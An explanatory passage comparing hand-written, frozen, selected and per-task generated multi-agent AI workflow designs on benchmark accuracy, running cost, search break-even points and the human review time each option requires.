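Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *FlowBank*, compared all four on five benchmarks of mathematics, programming, general knowledge and reading. GPT-4o mini did the agents' work in every case. The table includes the best hand-written method and the best frozen design:

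| Option | Method | Average score | Running cost (frozen design = 1) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hand-written | MultiPersona | 63.87 | 0.21 |
| Frozen design from a search | AFlow | 70.40 | 1.00 |
| Choice among a few stored designs | FlowBank | 73.40 | 0.85 |
| New design for every question | ScoreFlow | 69.51 | 1.22 |

MultiPersona is a general prompting method that wasn't designed for these benchmarks, so the first row probably understates what careful hand design can achieve. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* that expert-designed teams performed better and cost less than generated ones.

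FlowBank first searches for designs that solve questions the others miss. It then keeps the smallest set that can solve at least 96 percent of what the whole pool can, and trains a program to pick a design for each new question. On competition mathematics, FlowBank scored 69.34, but always picking the right design from the set would have scored 83.74. Keeping the whole pool raised the best possible score to 92.04 but lowered the actual score to 68.11, because the program had more ways to pick badly. The shorter list therefore scored higher, and it also gives reviewers fewer designs to read.

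FlowBank's candidates include ScoreFlow. A company that wants to approve every design in advance would have to leave ScoreFlow out, which might lower FlowBank's score.

### One good workflow, run five times

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*, tested how much a new workflow for each question adds. They ran AFlow's search and kept its five best workflows, then compared them with ScoreFlow. Qwen-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did the agents' work. Besides accuracy in a single run, they measured coverage, the share of questions that at least one of several runs answered correctly:

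| Benchmark | Best workflow, one run | New workflow per question, one run | Best workflow, coverage of five runs | Five best workflows, coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading (DROP) | 90.30 | 91.48 | 92.45 | 93.87 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 99.24 | 98.91 | 99.24 | 100.00 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.58 | 97.79 | 96.87 | 97.35 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 82.92 | 84.35 | 83.39 | 87.04 |

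Running the best workflow five times gave coverage within one percentage point of ScoreFlow's accuracy on every benchmark, higher on two and lower on two. Wang and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of designing a workflow for each query could come from reusing a few workflows, or even from repeating one.

However, this comparison gives the frozen workflow five attempts and ScoreFlow only one. A user with five different answers still has to work out which is right. That is easy when the answers are programs that can be tested, but much harder for a question about a text. In an experiment in *Designing Agentic AI Workflow Portfolios under Imperfect Selection and Compute Cost* (2026), a model chose among four candidate answers, and its estimated accuracy was only 54.2 percent.

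The single-run columns are a fairer comparison, and they also favour the frozen design once the work of oversight is taken into account. ScoreFlow led by an average of 0.87 points on these four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues also tested two others, on which AFlow was slightly ahead, and including them reduces ScoreFlow's average lead to 0.44 points. That is a small gain compared with the work of reviewing a new workflow every time.

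### Designed teams and random teams

In *PRISM*, Phuong, Li and Wang (2026) trained a designer model that chooses the agents' roles and connections for each question. Its teams, which averaged about three agents, outperformed the other methods on six benchmarks. They then used 91 multiple-choice algebra questions to test whether the choice of roles mattered.

For each of these questions, a weaker designer had picked its favourite team, one Math Solver and two Programming Experts. Phuong and colleagues replaced these roles with others but kept everything else the same, including the underlying model (Qwen2.5-7B) and the arrangement of the agents in a chain. They ran each version three times:

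| Roles in the team | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| PRISM's choice for that question | 77.66% |
| PRISM's choices, shuffled between questions | 78.39% |
| Random roles, same number of agents | 75.46% |
| The weaker designer's choice | 61.54% |
| The weaker designer's roles in another order | 53.85% |

The difference between PRISM's teams and the random ones could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). When the researchers scored each question by the majority result of its three runs, the random teams even solved more questions, 75 to 72. Giving a question a team that PRISM had designed for a different question made no detectable difference either. But the weaker designer's team was clearly worse than PRISM's (p = 0.0009).

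On these questions, avoiding a bad team therefore added about 16 points, while matching the team to the question had no measurable benefit. A company can avoid a bad team by testing one design properly and then keeping it unchanged.

With only 91 questions, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from matching. A rough 95 percent confidence interval, based on the majority results, runs from 12 points in favour of the random teams to 5 points in favour of PRISM's. The questions also come from a group where the weaker designer always chose the same roles, which may have made a benefit harder to detect. The model is also small and old. Phuong and colleagues do not claim that matching is useless.

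Their other measurements suggest that reviewers would spend much of their time on differences that don't matter. They had PRISM design a team eight times for each of 200 questions, and the question accounted for only 5.8 percent of the variety in the designs, with the rest mostly due to chance.

### When a search pays for itself

Searching for a design costs money before the company uses it. El and colleagues compared this cost with the benefit on four benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote 30 designs in each search, and GPT-3.5 ran them. The best hand-made design averaged 49.0 on new questions. ADAS's method, which shows the designer model all its earlier designs, raised the average to 52.2. Hiding the earlier designs raised it to 55.9, so the designer seems to have learned little from them.

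The designs also tended to solve the same questions, which limits the benefit of choosing among them. El and colleagues also found that, for about 95 percent of the questions, at least one of 90 designs gave the right answer. Lucky guesses could explain part of that figure, because two of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and 90 guesses at a question with four options would almost certainly include the right one.

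El and colleagues calculated how often a company must use a design before each correct answer costs less than with a hand-made one. If the search costs C, the two designs cost c_new and c_hand per question, and their accuracies are a_new and a_hand, then the break-even number of uses is:

n = C / (c_hand × a_new / a_hand − c_new)

Suppose searching for a team design costs $17.50 and raises accuracy from 60 to 70 percent, while the cost per question rises from 1 cent to 1.05 cents. The cost per correct answer then falls from about 1.67 cents to 1.5 cents, and the search pays for itself after 15,000 questions. El and colleagues found that searching paid for itself after about 15,000 questions on two benchmarks, but never did on the other two, because the gain in accuracy didn't make up for the higher running cost.

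These figures leave out the cost of human review and the value of a correct answer. In the invented example, one hour of an engineer's time at $60 would raise the break-even point to about 66,000 questions. If each additional correct answer is worth a dollar, the search and the review together pay for themselves after about 780 questions. The figure of 15,000 is therefore not a general threshold, especially for work that is worth much more than it costs to run.

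### Evidence for a new design each time

The strongest evidence for designing a team for each task comes from tests that mix different types of task. Cheng and colleagues tested OOPMAS on 120 programming, mathematics and reading questions, using GPT-5 to carry out the tasks. It scored 89.6 percent, compared with 71.5 percent for ADAS, the best of the other methods. AFlow, which used a single workflow for all the questions, scored 90 percent on programming and zero on mathematics and reading.

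A frozen design can also fail when the tasks change but the kind of work stays the same. On a harder set of 180 questions, AFlow's programming score was zero because its workflow was designed to complete a single function, and many of the new tasks required a whole program. OOPMAS scored 90.8 percent on this set and ADAS scored 72.3 percent.

Per-task design was more worthwhile with better models. With GPT-5.2, OOPMAS scored 92.4 percent on the first set, about 27 points more than AFlow. With the much weaker GPT-5-nano, it scored 51.0 percent to AFlow's 65.4 percent because the model wrote unreliable code for its agents. Dochkina similarly found that free choice of roles helped a strong model and hurt a weaker one.

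The size of OOPMAS's lead is doubtful, however. OOPMAS repairs workflows using their scores on the same questions they are meant to answer. A company rarely has the correct answer to a new task, although good software tests could partly replace it. Cheng and colleagues also report the better of two configurations. AFlow scored only 30.0 percent with GPT-5, less than half its score with GPT-5-nano, so an unlucky search probably explains part of the gap.

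AFlow's failure on mixed work does not rule out reusable designs. A company could keep one fixed design each for programming, mathematics and reading, and send each question to the right one. Cheng and colleagues object that this requires several designs and a way to choose among them, but five designs are still far fewer than one per task. OOPMAS was also expensive, costing $271 for the harder set, compared with an estimated $25 for ADAS.

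*EvoMAS* (2026) provides some of the best evidence that generated teams can do more than repeat a single agent's work. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, its teams using Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 7.7 points higher than single agents with the same token budget. Letting a single agent retry until it had used 31 million tokens raised its score only from 70.4 to 71.4 percent. This supports using a generated team for such work, but a frozen team might have done as well.

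Other comparisons found no such advantage. Jwalapuram and colleagues report that generated teams consistently did worse than a single model that answered several times and took the most common answer, even though the teams cost up to ten times as much. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with optimized prompts led a similarly optimized single agent by 1.5 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). Whether generated teams do better seems to depend heavily on the tasks and on how the designer model works.

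### Longer tasks

Most of these comparisons use short questions with one correct answer. Repairing 40 files takes much longer, can partly succeed, and gives the agents more chances to divide the work badly, so a design that suits the task might matter more there.

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from longer tasks in *ST-Bench*. They adapted 100 data-analysis tasks from published research on rivers, crops and wetlands, and ran them with GPT-5. A single agent with one turn scored 11.0 out of 100. The best team used a workflow that GPTSwarm, a search method, had produced for a whole category of tasks. It scored 32.0 and took about 4.5 times as long as the single agent. W4S, which writes a new workflow for each request, scored 29.4 and took 1.85 times as long as the single agent.

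The reused design scored slightly higher, while the new designs saved a lot of computing time. Both beat the single agent mainly because they produced usable numbers more often. When the systems did produce usable numbers, most met a similar share of the quality targets, 50 to 58 percent. A single agent that can check its output and try again might therefore close much of the gap without a team.

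### Review effort for 1,000 tasks

None of these experiments measured how long people need to oversee the designs. The calculation below uses invented but plausible figures for a company with 1,000 tasks:

- An engineer needs 10 minutes to read a design carefully.
- Testing a reusable design takes 8 hours. This includes repeated runs, and harmful requests like those in the misevolution experiment.
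- With five approved designs, testing the program that chooses among them takes another 8 hours.
- With a new design for every task, engineers spend 8 hours testing a sample of the designer model's scripts and also read every script before it runs.

The calculation leaves out the time to write a team by hand, which could be a week or more, and the checks on the finished work, which all four options need.

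| Option | Reading | Testing | Total review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hand-written team | 10 minutes | 8 hours | 8.2 hours |
| Frozen design from a search | 10 minutes | 8 hours | 8.2 hours |
| Choice among five approved designs | 50 minutes | 48 hours | 48.8 hours |
| New design for every task | 167 hours | 8 hours | 174.7 hours |

Doubling the testing time doesn't change the order of the options. The order does depend on the assumption that somebody reads every new design. If engineers read only one in 20, the last option takes 16.3 hours, which is less than the five approved designs take, but 950 teams then run without anyone having read their designs.

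Repeated designs would be a better reason to read less. PRISM produced only 18 different designs for the 91 algebra questions. At that rate, 1,000 tasks would produce about 198, and reviewing them would take about 41 hours if a program recognized the repeats. Ke and colleagues' trained orchestrator also reused a few arrangements for each type of question. But a designer model that writes new prompts into every script would rarely repeat a design exactly, and prompts can contain the mistakes a reviewer is looking for.

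Whether the additional review is worthwhile depends on how many failures the new designs prevent. Compared with a frozen design, reading every script adds about 10 minutes per task. If a failed task takes two hours to put right, the new designs have to prevent a failure in at least 8.3 percent of tasks:

10 minutes / 120 minutes = 0.083

ScoreFlow's 0.87-point lead in Wang and colleagues' experiment would save only about one minute per task. An 18.1-point lead, such as OOPMAS's over ADAS, would save almost 22 minutes, easily enough to justify the time spent reading the design. Using five approved designs adds only about 2.4 minutes of review per task, less than the 3.6 minutes that FlowBank's 3-point lead over AFlow would save. These scores come from benchmarks, so a company should measure the difference on its own tasks before relying on it.

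If a failure takes 20 hours to fix, even a 0.87-point lead saves roughly as much time as the 10 minutes spent reading the design. But 10 minutes is probably too little time to review a design whose failures take that long to fix.

Designing a team for each task can also take less time when there are few tasks. Reading 20 new scripts takes a little over three hours, while testing one frozen design takes 8. A company could therefore use a frozen design for its monthly login repairs and have a designer model write a script for a new team when an unusual job comes up, such as moving all its invoices to a different payment system. If that job comes up again, engineers can test the saved script and add it to the approved designs.
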